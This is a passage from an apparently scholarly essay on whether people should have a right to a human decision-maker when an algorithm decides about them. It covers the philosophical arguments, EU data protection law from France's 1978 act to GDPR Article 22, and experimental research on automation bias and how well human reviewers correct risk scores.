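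He does accept a narrower version, which depends on the difference between predicting the future and establishing the past. In one example, a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour, so if both turn out to be wrong, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight.

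Legal evidence can differ in the same way. A penalty based on group statistics would fall on a person whatever she had done, so it gives her no reason to behave well. Huq concludes that statistical evidence is a poor basis for punishment meant to deter. But he adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so the individual has no complaint, and that most government uses of machine learning are predictions anyway.

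The first of those additions is unconvincing. Someone who loses her benefits because people like her often cheat can object on her own behalf that nothing she did could have made a difference. An agency that infers fraud from a profile is making a finding about the past, even if its software labels the output a risk score. Huq's reply is much stronger for real predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. It doesn't refute Binns's ideal, but it makes it hard to claim that human officials meet that ideal in practice.

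### Being heard

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost a chance at federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the error until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and considers it perhaps the most powerful case for his opponents.

An old argument for a human decision-maker holds that someone who stands to lose something important should learn the reasons and have a chance to answer them. A model uses only the inputs its builders selected, so it cannot account for a fact or an excuse they did not foresee, and a person must be available to listen. Listening can improve the decision, because the affected person often knows things that are missing from the file. The argument also values the hearing itself. American courts speak of everyone's right to a day in court, and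 the psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people who feel an official has listened to them are more likely to obey the law later, although other researchers dispute the evidence.

Huq doubts that a hearing is valuable for its own sake. He argues that criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers, and that many find the court as baffling as any algorithm. The best explanation of a complicated model, he adds, may come from a second program built to explain it. He suspects that the rest of the case for a hearing is a wish for human company that our children may not share. He seems to dismiss hearings too quickly, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer still expects a judge to consider what the lawyer says, and a wish can matter even if later generations don't share it.

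On results, he makes several points:

- Reviewers add errors as well as removing them. Probation officers who overrode risk scores made the system less accurate in two studies he cites.
- Undeserving people will appeal too. Huq calls them Elizabeth Taylors and sees no cheap way to tell them from the Catherines. Money and education may predict who appeals better than the merits do.
- A wrongly reversed refusal has victims. A released defendant may commit a violent crime, and a benefit that goes to the wrong claimant is unavailable to a needier one.
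- Many legal rules allow only a fixed set of facts to count, so a new kind of reason could not change the answer.
- Individual appeals may delay improvements to the model that would help everyone.

Limiting appeals to refused applicants who narrowly missed the threshold would reduce the cost, but Huq thinks most of these problems would remain.

His main historical example is federal sentencing. Until 2005, American judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew sharply. One study found that they had doubled, so that a defendant could receive six more months depending on which judge was assigned to the case. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

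The example is less damaging than it looks, because it shows that judges became less consistent, not that their sentences became worse. Huq concedes that judging a disparity requires a theory of punishment. The change also gave judges discretion in every case, whereas under a right to review the person affected starts the process and brings information to it.

The point about fixed legal criteria does not apply to Catherine Taylor's case, because the false entry in her background check concerned a fact that did matter. An audit might find that 2% of background checks are wrong without finding that hers is one of them. Her complaint would also help repair the wider system, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose a system's faults.

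Technology has weakened part of this argument, because software is no longer limited to a fixed list of inputs. A language model can read a letter of explanation and respond to each point in it. Whether writing to such a program counts as a hearing depends on whether being heard requires a listener who understands, which brings back Weizenbaum's question.

### Role reversal

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments about human accuracy to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that would last. They argue that citizens in a democracy are equals, so anyone who judges should also be open to judgment. A juror can look at the defendant and think that their places could have been reversed. They write that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants, because a machine that never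 faces trial cannot judge as an equal, even if its verdicts are better.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that reversible roles make mercy easier. They also argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that no one could automate it even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy requires reversible roles when the judges are human. But the requirement serves further ends, and an AI judge might achieve them in another way. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, a judge with no interests to protect may not need the same restraint.

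That reply works if role reversal is a means to fair treatment. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson appear to mean that the exchange of places itself makes a verdict an act of self-government, in which case the reply fails. A different problem with their view is that humans can often exchange roles only in theory. A wealthy judge could someday need housing assistance, but she has little reason to imagine it. The argument suits juries, whose members come from the public, better than it suits officials, and it hardly applies to decisions made by banks.

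Huq's remarks on mercy are relevant to the later version. He says that mercy is a discretionary gift, so nobody can have a right to it, and that it is becoming rare even in criminal justice. But people might still have a right to ask for mercy from someone able to grant it. Huq also notes that officials can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has produced its result, so this part of the argument does not require them to make the original decision.

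### Legitimacy

The philosopher John Danaher argues that procedures for public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. He concludes that relying on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces active participation. Koulu also discusses the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who wants people to be able to contest automated decisions because some things about a person cannot be computed. Koulu observes that law is so centered on human actors that it treats corporations as persons to maintain the fiction of a human actor. But she finds that lawyers tend to assert the need for human control without explaining it, and she doubts that a human overseer provides the legitimacy they want.

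One response is that public power rarely meets Danaher's standard now. Legislatures change people's lives by statute without hearing them individually, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without giving reasons. Huq adds that an algorithm does embody reasons, those its makers had for choosing its aims and data. Because the makers settled these reasons in advance, an official cannot adjust them to suit a grudge.

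He concedes more here than elsewhere. Human decisions slow the state down, which may be valuable when its power is lethal, as with armed drones. People can also leave the purposes of a law partly open and revise them from case to case, whereas a model of the kind he discusses needs a fully specified goal. In a footnote, he admits he may have no complete answer to the claim that law earns a citizen's allegiance only by involving her personally. He objects that an individual right is a poor tool for these purposes, because scattered claimants asking for reviews will not restrain a powerful agency, and legislatures can build checks elsewhere.

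Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human selection, which found far fewer. On accuracy alone, this was plainly a mistake. But ignoring the residents would also have been a problem for an elected government, and putting a human reviewer behind the tool would not have solved it. Legitimacy seems to require public authority over whether and how to use a system, and some way to contest what it does. Brownsword's social licence addresses the first requirement, and individual review addresses the second.

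### A well-calibrated machine instead

Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its percentages match actual outcomes, so that about 20 of every 100 people with a 20% score default. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system should have sound training data, meet common industry standards of performance and respect due process, privacy and equality. Experts could inspect its code and test its behaviour in use. He offers the idea tentatively and leaves much of the definition for later.

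Equality is the hardest part to define. A bail tool can wrongly label people dangerous at different rates in different racial groups, and there are several ways to measure those rates. Mathematicians have shown that the common measures generally cannot all be equal across groups at once, so someone must choose which inequality to accept. Huq treats this as a question of equity that returning to human judges would not solve.

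Huq also limits which decisions machines should make. They need enough past data and a measurable outcome, and critics doubt that anyone has a sound measure of a propensity to violence or of what a teacher contributes. He considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which concedes much of Weizenbaum's argument. Sentencing, as the New York bail researchers warned, involves more than predicting reoffending, and applying a benefits rule may require judging whether a claimant has suffered hardship. Huq nonetheless considers machines suited to the predictive judgments in sentencing, but that works only if someone else decides the rest of the sentence.

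The proposed right would help groups of applicants harmed by a bad model. It would do less for Catherine Taylor, who could lose her housing through a false record in a system that met every standard. She would also need money and experts to prove that the model was flawed, whereas correcting a mistaken identity may take one official an afternoon. Because the right is enforceable in court, a person would eventually hear the dispute anyway. A legislature could require both a tested model and a human reviewer.

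### If the machine were always right

A hypothetical machine that never makes a factual or predictive error is useful for separating arguments about mistakes from arguments about who should decide.

| Argument | Does it survive a perfectly accurate machine? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum's choosing | Yes | A human decider wherever a case calls for judgment |
| Dignity | Yes, if processing someone as an object is itself a wrong | An attentive human decider, or on Brownsword's view human moral judgment in the design |
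| Individual justice | Only if assessment without generalisation matters apart from the result | A human decider |
| Being heard | Not as a way to correct errors, but yes as a claim to an answer | Human review |
| Role reversal | Yes | A human decider, although review is enough for mercy |
| Legitimacy | Yes | Public control of the system and a way to contest its decisions |

Huq's best evidence concerns error, so it has the least force against the surviving arguments, which don't depend on accuracy. He responds to those by questioning their vague concepts and arguing that institutions could pursue the same values by other means. These objections shift the burden of proof, but they don't refute someone who would accept less accuracy to have a human decide.

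The imaginary machine is also a problem for the defenders of review. If it is always right about the facts, a reviewer who changes a result for factual reasons must be wrong. She could still listen, explain and occasionally show mercy, but an appeal that can almost never succeed shows little respect for the person making it. Real systems make mistakes, so review can also correct them. A refused loan applicant can ask for review on that ground alone, without an argument about dignity. Some argument of that kind is needed to demand that an analyst decide every application when the model decides better.

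## The first legal limits on decisions by machine, 1978 to 2018

In 1978, two years after Weizenbaum published his book, France passed a law limiting decisions by machine. The EU adopted the idea in a 1995 directive and again in the GDPR in 2016. Both kept much of the French wording, including the condition that the rule applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That condition has had more effect than any other on whom the rule protects.

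### The French act of 1978

The French parliament passed its data protection act in December 1977, and it became law on 6 January 1978. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), begins by requiring computing to serve every citizen without harming human identity, human rights, privacy or freedom. Article 2 restricts decisions that involve judging someone's behaviour. A court may not base such a decision on automated processing that describes the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and private organisations may use it, but not as the only basis for such a decision.

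An employer could therefore use a computer-generated personality profile if he also considered something else, but a judge could not rely on one at all. Read literally, the rule for courts would probably also stop judges from using risk scores to support their decisions, including scores from the kind of bail model that Kleinberg and colleagues built. That would be a serious loss if the scores would improve judges' decisions. France has still kept the rule. After a 2016 law opened court rulings to the public, and so to software that analyses them, the justice ministry cited the rule in an answer to the Assemblée nationale.

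Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them, even if a person made the final decision.

### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

Few countries copied France at first. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, lists only Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The European Commission, worried that differing national laws would obstruct trade within Europe, proposed a common directive in 1990. France insisted that the directive include a rule on automated decisions.

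The Commission gave two reasons for the rule, which Bygrave quotes. In 1990 it wrote that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, which they cannot do if an institution looks only at their "data shadow". This is close to the argument for being heard. In 1992 it added that software's output "has an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists now call this tendency automation bias.

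The rule covers decisions made solely by software, so it seems not to address the second fear, since an official who defers to software is still present and signs the decision. The Commission apparently meant to cover this case anyway. It explained that a user must not strictly apply whatever the system produces, and that "human judgement must have its place". But it put this explanation in a commentary, and the word "solely" remained in the article itself.

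Article 15 of the European Union's Data Protection Directive, as adopted in 1995, gave everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected her, where the processing was meant to evaluate personal qualities such as her creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 12 added a right to know the logic behind such decisions.

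There were two exceptions, one for decisions authorised by a law that protected the person's interests and one for decisions about entering into or performing a contract. The contract exception required no safeguards if the person got what she had asked for. Bygrave thought this was a mistake, because a bank's software might approve a loan but ignore details that would have qualified the borrower for a larger one on better terms, and she might never find out. If the software refused the loan, the bank had to provide a safeguard, such as letting her give her point of view. The Commission had suggested that a bank should delay its final answer until a person had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

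### Why the article was hardly used

Bygrave compared Article 15 to a house of cards because the right disappeared if any one of its conditions was not met. For example, a cash machine that refused a withdrawal because the account was empty made an automated decision, but it did not evaluate the customer's character, so the right did not apply. Decisions that met every condition still seemed rare in 2000.

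Using the right successfully did not achieve much either. On Bygrave's reading, the controller (the body that determines why and how personal data are processed) had to review the criteria behind the decision critically, but did not have to change them or consider new ones. An applicant who objected could therefore receive the same refusal.

Enforcement was also weak. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) notes that few companies complied with the directive, partly because fines were so low. As late as 2017, the French regulator's maximum fine against Facebook was €150,000. *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information* (Bringas Colmenarejo, 2025) reports that citizens and lawyers rarely used Article 15 and that it never came before the EU's Court of Justice.

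### The four conditions of Article 22

The GDPR replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly. Its Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, divides this into four conditions:

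- There must be a decision. Bygrave argued under the directive that the label does not matter, so an organisation cannot escape by calling its decision advice, but the output must bind the organisation to some degree. It is harder to say who decides when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.
- The decision must rest "solely" on what follows. Because people write all software, Bygrave did not take the word literally and asked instead whether any person had a real influence on the outcome. If nobody actively assessed the result before it became final, the decision counts as automated even if it carries someone's name.
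- It must rest on automated processing of personal data. Profiling is included, but Bringas Colmenarejo thinks the wording also covers processing that evaluates nobody. On that view, a program that rejects every applicant under 18 can fall under Article 22, although it would have fallen outside the directive.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. Withdrawing a pension that the law grants has a legal effect, and refusing someone credit has a similarly significant one. Bygrave had suggested that the insult of being judged by a machine might be significant enough by itself. The word "similarly" makes that harder to argue now, because an insult does not much resemble a change in someone's legal position.

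### Exceptions and safeguards

An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

"Necessary" is a hard standard to meet here, since banks made loans long before they had software. When the European Parliament proposed a consent exception to the directive, the Commission rejected it in 1992 because job-seekers and employers do not negotiate as equals. The GDPR accepts consent but sets a high standard for it, which Hoofnagle and colleagues compare to the standard for consent to medical treatment. A box that an applicant must tick to be considered for a loan may not meet that standard.

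An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply even if she got what she asked for, so the GDPR closes the loophole that Bygrave had criticised. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A benefit claimant's right to a human reviewer may therefore depend on national legislation, while a bank customer's comes from the GDPR itself.

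A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Even under one of the exceptions, an organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must add suitable safeguards. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the GDPR's general restrictions on sensitive data have a drawback, since a bank that holds no data on ethnic origin will find it hard to check whether its model discriminates on that ground.

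Organisations must also tell people that they use this kind of automated decision-making and how it may affect them, and give them useful information about its logic. Scholars have long argued over whether this gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

Hoofnagle and colleagues see a clear preference in the GDPR for keeping humans in the loop. That describes the main rule well, because an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person decide. But the exceptions let software decide and bring in a person only if the applicant asks, which is the weaker of anthropocentrists' two demands.

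### A prohibition or a right to invoke

"The right not to be subject to a decision" can be read as prohibiting organisations from making such decisions unless an exception applies, or as allowing them to go ahead until somebody objects. National laws under the directive had already differed on this, with Belgium enacting a prohibition and Norway giving people a right that they had to invoke.

Suppose a lender automatically refuses 10,000 applicants and no exception applies. If Article 22 is a prohibition, all 10,000 refusals are unlawful and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. If it is a right to object, the lender has to reconsider only the refusals that applicants challenge. Many applicants would not know they could challenge a refusal because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius observes, most people ignore privacy notices. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) describe the consequences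 of the choice between these readings as far-reaching for individuals, companies and public authorities in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*.

The wording gives some support to those who read the rule as a right to object. The GDPR calls it a right and groups it with others that people must exercise, such as the right to have data erased. Stockholm University's *Does the GDPR Prohibit Automated Decision-Making?* reports that some scholars find further support in the drafting history.

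Bringas Colmenarejo draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies. The European Parliament's draft contained an explicit right to object to profiling, which is not in the final Article 22. A separate article covers objections and does not mention automated decisions. Under the preamble, such decisions "should be allowed" in the exceptional cases, which would be odd wording if they were allowed anyway. She adds that a right to contest would be redundant if people had to object first. This point is weaker, because the right to contest applies only under an exception, where an objection would fail.

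The national data protection regulators jointly described Article 22 as a general prohibition in 2017, and France wrote such a prohibition into its own law. The Court of Justice took the same view in its 2023 judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA. This is the better reading, mainly because a right to object would give the least protection to people who do not know that software has made a decision about them.

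### The same refusal with and without a clerk

The designer whose income fell during parental leave now applies for her loan on the bank's website. The software scores her, the light turns red and a refusal appears on her screen. Article 22 applies because the refusal is a decision that nobody looked at, it rests on a profile built from her personal data, and losing the credit affects her significantly.

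The bank will probably reply that automation is necessary for the contract, or that she consented. If the bank is right, the refusal is lawful, but she can ask for an employee to reconsider it, explain the fall in her income, and contest the result. If the bank's model also used data about an illness, the exception for contracts would not be enough without her explicit consent or a suitable law. If no exception applies, the bank should not have let the software decide.

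If a clerk signs the refusal after the same software produces the same red light, the bank will argue that the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. If that argument succeeds, the bank no longer needs an exception, and the designer loses all three safeguards, including the right to a review, because a person was supposedly involved already. She can still ask to see her data, have mistakes corrected and complain of discrimination.

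Under Bygrave's test, Article 22 still applies if the clerk signed without assessing the result, but the decision was hers if she opened the file, considered the parental leave and agreed with the score. The designer receives the same letter in both cases and cannot easily tell which happened.

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. He quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that a person may "rubber stamp" a decision for lack of time, context or skills. This is close to the danger the Commission described in 1992, but much of it falls outside the rule, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

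The European Parliament's draft of the GDPR would have restricted profiling with serious effects if it rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. Having a clerk sign off on an automated decision would have done little to avoid the restriction, although courts would have had to decide when a score predominates. The final text returned to the narrower wording, "solely".

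### Police data and Convention 108+

The GDPR does not cover police work on criminal offences. A separate directive, also adopted in 2016, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her. The only exception is for decisions authorised by law, so police cannot rely on consent or a contract. That law must give a suspect at least a right to human intervention, which Article 22 does not guarantee to a benefit claimant. The directive still has the same gap as Article 22, because an officer who acts on a risk score can say that the decision was not solely automated.

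The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, revised its data protection treaty in 2018. The revised treaty, Convention 108+, gives people a right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone has considered their views. It makes an exception for decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

The treaty also lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following Veale and Edwards, considers this more generous than the GDPR because it applies whether or not the decision has significant effects. It also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so the designer could ask how the bank had reached her score even if a clerk signed the refusal. France's 1978 act had already given people the right to ask for this reasoning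 and to contest it.

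## How well people supervise machines, from 1983

European law limited only decisions made "solely" by software, so it relied on the people involved in other decisions to notice and correct the software's errors. Operators in chemical plants and cockpits had long played a similar role, watching automatic equipment and taking over when it failed. Psychologists studied those operators first, and researchers later ran similar experiments with risk scores, loans and mammograms.

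### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. The designers automate what they can and leave the operators with the rest, usually watching the equipment and taking over when something goes wrong, two tasks that automation makes people worse at.

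Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output by hand smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct the error. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a novice when she has to step in. She will also need more skill than usual, because the plant will be behaving strangely. Bainbridge reported a concern that existing automated plants depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience.

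Someone who takes over also needs to know what is going on. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act on whatever she can take in at once.

Experiments had shown by 1983 that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but somebody must then notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

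Bainbridge also saw a more basic problem with asking an operator to monitor an automatic system, which she called "an impossible task". A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how to do even that if human judgment was too poor for the job in the first place.

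Some of this matters less in an office. A benefits officer can usually put a difficult file aside for an hour, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. But the loss of practice carries over. Risk analysts at German banks see only the yellow cases, so a new analyst may never learn what an ordinary application looks like. The impossible task also carries over whenever a bank buys a model because it predicts defaults better than the analysts, then relies on the analysts to spot its bad predictions.

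Her remedies were expensive. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. If they had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if a better method existed. She advised against planting artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

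### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to follow a target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and told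 them that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that aided students obeyed about 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six wrong instructions.

The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth having. The bias is a problem mainly for an organisation that relies on the user to catch the aid's failures.

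The students thought that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, and they still followed it, so blind faith does not explain these results. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals make the same mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

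The EDPS adds that staff may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to have been right, a cause that laboratory experiments mostly leave out. Reviewers can blame the software if they follow a bad recommendation, but they have nobody else to blame if they override a good one.

### Risk scores in the hands of laypeople

The students in the simulator could have found the right answer on their instruments, but a judge or loan officer has nothing similar to check, because nobody yet knows what the defendant or borrower will do.

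In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and showed each one short profiles of 25 real defendants. The participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would miss court or be rearrested. Courts had released all these defendants, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes. Some participants also saw a risk score from a statistical model that used the defendant's age, offence and criminal record.

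Each estimate was scored as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A perfect estimate scores 1, and a wrong one made with complete certainty scores 0. Participants who did not see the model's estimates averaged 0.756, barely better than the 0.75 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Those who saw them averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807. Seeing the model's estimates therefore improved people's forecasts, but the changes people made to those estimates reduced their accuracy on average.

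Participants also judged their own performance poorly. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do. Their opinions of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. This is less surprising given that they never learned what had happened to the defendants, but judges and loan officers often decide without such feedback too.

A defendant's race affected how much the model's risk score influenced participants. Green and Chen measured this influence on a scale where 0 means that participants ignored the score and 1 means that they adopted it. For example, if people would estimate a risk of 30% unaided and the score is 50%, an answer of 40% represents an influence of 0.5. When the score was higher than unaided participants' estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower,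 race made almost no difference.

Participants also went above the model's estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. This seems to be partly double counting, because participants raised their estimates for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which the model already included. Those records were more common among the Black defendants. A court that tests a model for bias before using it would miss this, because the bias arises when people respond to the model. The participants were laypeople, however, so records of judges' overrides are a better guide to what happens in court.

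### Advice that people already agree with

Officials do not always defer to a machine. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition.

In a study where people assessed teachers, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

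The apparent conflict with the cockpit experiments is partly about what counts as automation bias. The students in the simulator had no human adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed a person's wrong instructions just as readily. It does show that they stopped checking their instruments, which defeats the purpose of having a person supervise the machine.

Selective following affects which errors a reviewer can catch. An officer who rejects only the recommendations that surprise her will correct some mistakes she would not have made herself, but she will let through those she shares with the system. There may be many of these if the system learned from the past decisions of officers like her. She may also reject a fair recommendation because it conflicts with a prejudice. An organisation that appoints a reviewer to guard against discrimination should therefore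 find out whether her errors differ from the system's.

### Training, explanations and a forced first judgment

Telling people to be careful seems to help little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students use the same simulator and a similar aid, alone or in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and others that they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

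Only the lesson on errors made a difference. Students who received it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 among those who were only told that they could check. The order to check, the on-screen reminder and the addition of a second person had no significant effect, although the second person also had multiplication problems to do. None of the measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no alert. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but this evidence suggests that awareness helps only with wrong alerts, not missing ones. A fraud investigator who receives only flagged claims is in a worse position than the students, because she never sees the frauds that the software missed.

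In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they performed. Pilots who felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this finding comes from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so even a reviewer's sincere account may be poor evidence of what she checked.

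The most useful comparison of different safeguards comes from a larger experiment that Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also published in 2019. They had 1,156 people assess defendants and 732 assess LendingClub loans, with 40 cases each. One group worked unaided. The others all saw a model's prediction, but in different ways:

- Some saw the prediction and nothing else.
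- Some found it already filled in as their answer and could change it.
- Some had to give their own estimate before they saw it, and could then revise.
- Some also saw which facts had pushed the prediction up or down.
- Some learned the real outcome after each case.

Explanations did not improve accuracy compared with the prediction alone, and they had no effect on trust in the Dutch police experiment. These results count against the idea that explaining a model will enable people to correct it. An explanation may still help applicants spot false entries in their files.

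The table below uses the same scoring rule as before. Its last row is a calculation, not a group in the experiment, and gives the score of someone who answered 30% for every case without reading any of them.

| Arrangement | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person sees the prediction, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Person sees the prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
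| Person estimates first, then sees the prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| The answer "30%" for every case | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Learning the outcomes made people less accurate. A defendant either breaks the terms of release or doesn't, and after seeing the first result many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, treating a question about probability as a yes-or-no question. Better-designed feedback might work, but reviewers may not learn to use a score well from experience alone.

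Requiring people to make their own judgment first worked best in both settings. These participants became better at the task even before they saw the model's prediction, apparently because they could compare their earlier estimates with the model's. When the model rated defendants as riskier than people did, judging first also reduced the difference between its influence on estimates for Black and white defendants from 0.38 to 0.07. Baum and Laux's distinction between an analyst who forms her own view and one who starts from the score therefore has measurable consequences. The drawback is time, since the reviewer has to judge every case twice.

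The improvement was small, though, and no arrangement did as well as the model alone. The last row makes the result look even worse. About 32% of the defendants broke the terms of release and 26% of the borrowers defaulted. Much of what the participants added was noise, since anyone who roughly knew these rates could have beaten the average participant who saw the prediction.

### When the combination beats the better of the two

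The largest summary of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared the combination with either people or AI alone, whichever did better, which is a demanding standard. In Green and Chen's first experiment, people with the score beat people without it, but the combination would still count as a loss because the model alone did better.

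On average, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in making decisions and to gain in creating something, such as a text. They also tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

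The last finding makes sense if the person has the final say. To do better than either she or the model would alone, she must know when to trust the model, and someone who is good at the task is more likely to know that. A person who is worse than the model has to recognise errors in a job it does better than she does, which is close to the task that Bainbridge called impossible. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that a hybrid system can end up with "the worst of both worlds", such as a slow process that still has human biases.

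It does not follow that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer in *Humanwashing*. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, and the accuracy of the model and its reviewer together rises from 82% to 87%. By the meta-analysis's standard, the combination has gone from a gain to a loss, but more people are getting the right decision. The improvement does strengthen the case for removing the reviewer if accuracy is all that matters.

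Results also varied a lot around the average of the 106 experiments. Some people have information that a model lacks, as the LendingClub reviewers apparently did, and an organisation can send them the cases where that is most likely, as the German banks try to do with their yellow lights. The EDPS recommends that systems report their confidence and pass on cases they cannot handle, though it warns that many systems are bad at recognising such cases. Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, a period mostly before ChatGPT. People may supervise a language model differently, since it can generate arguments for its answer and replies to objections, which could make its mistakes either easier to expose or more persuasive.

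### When a reviewer does more harm than good

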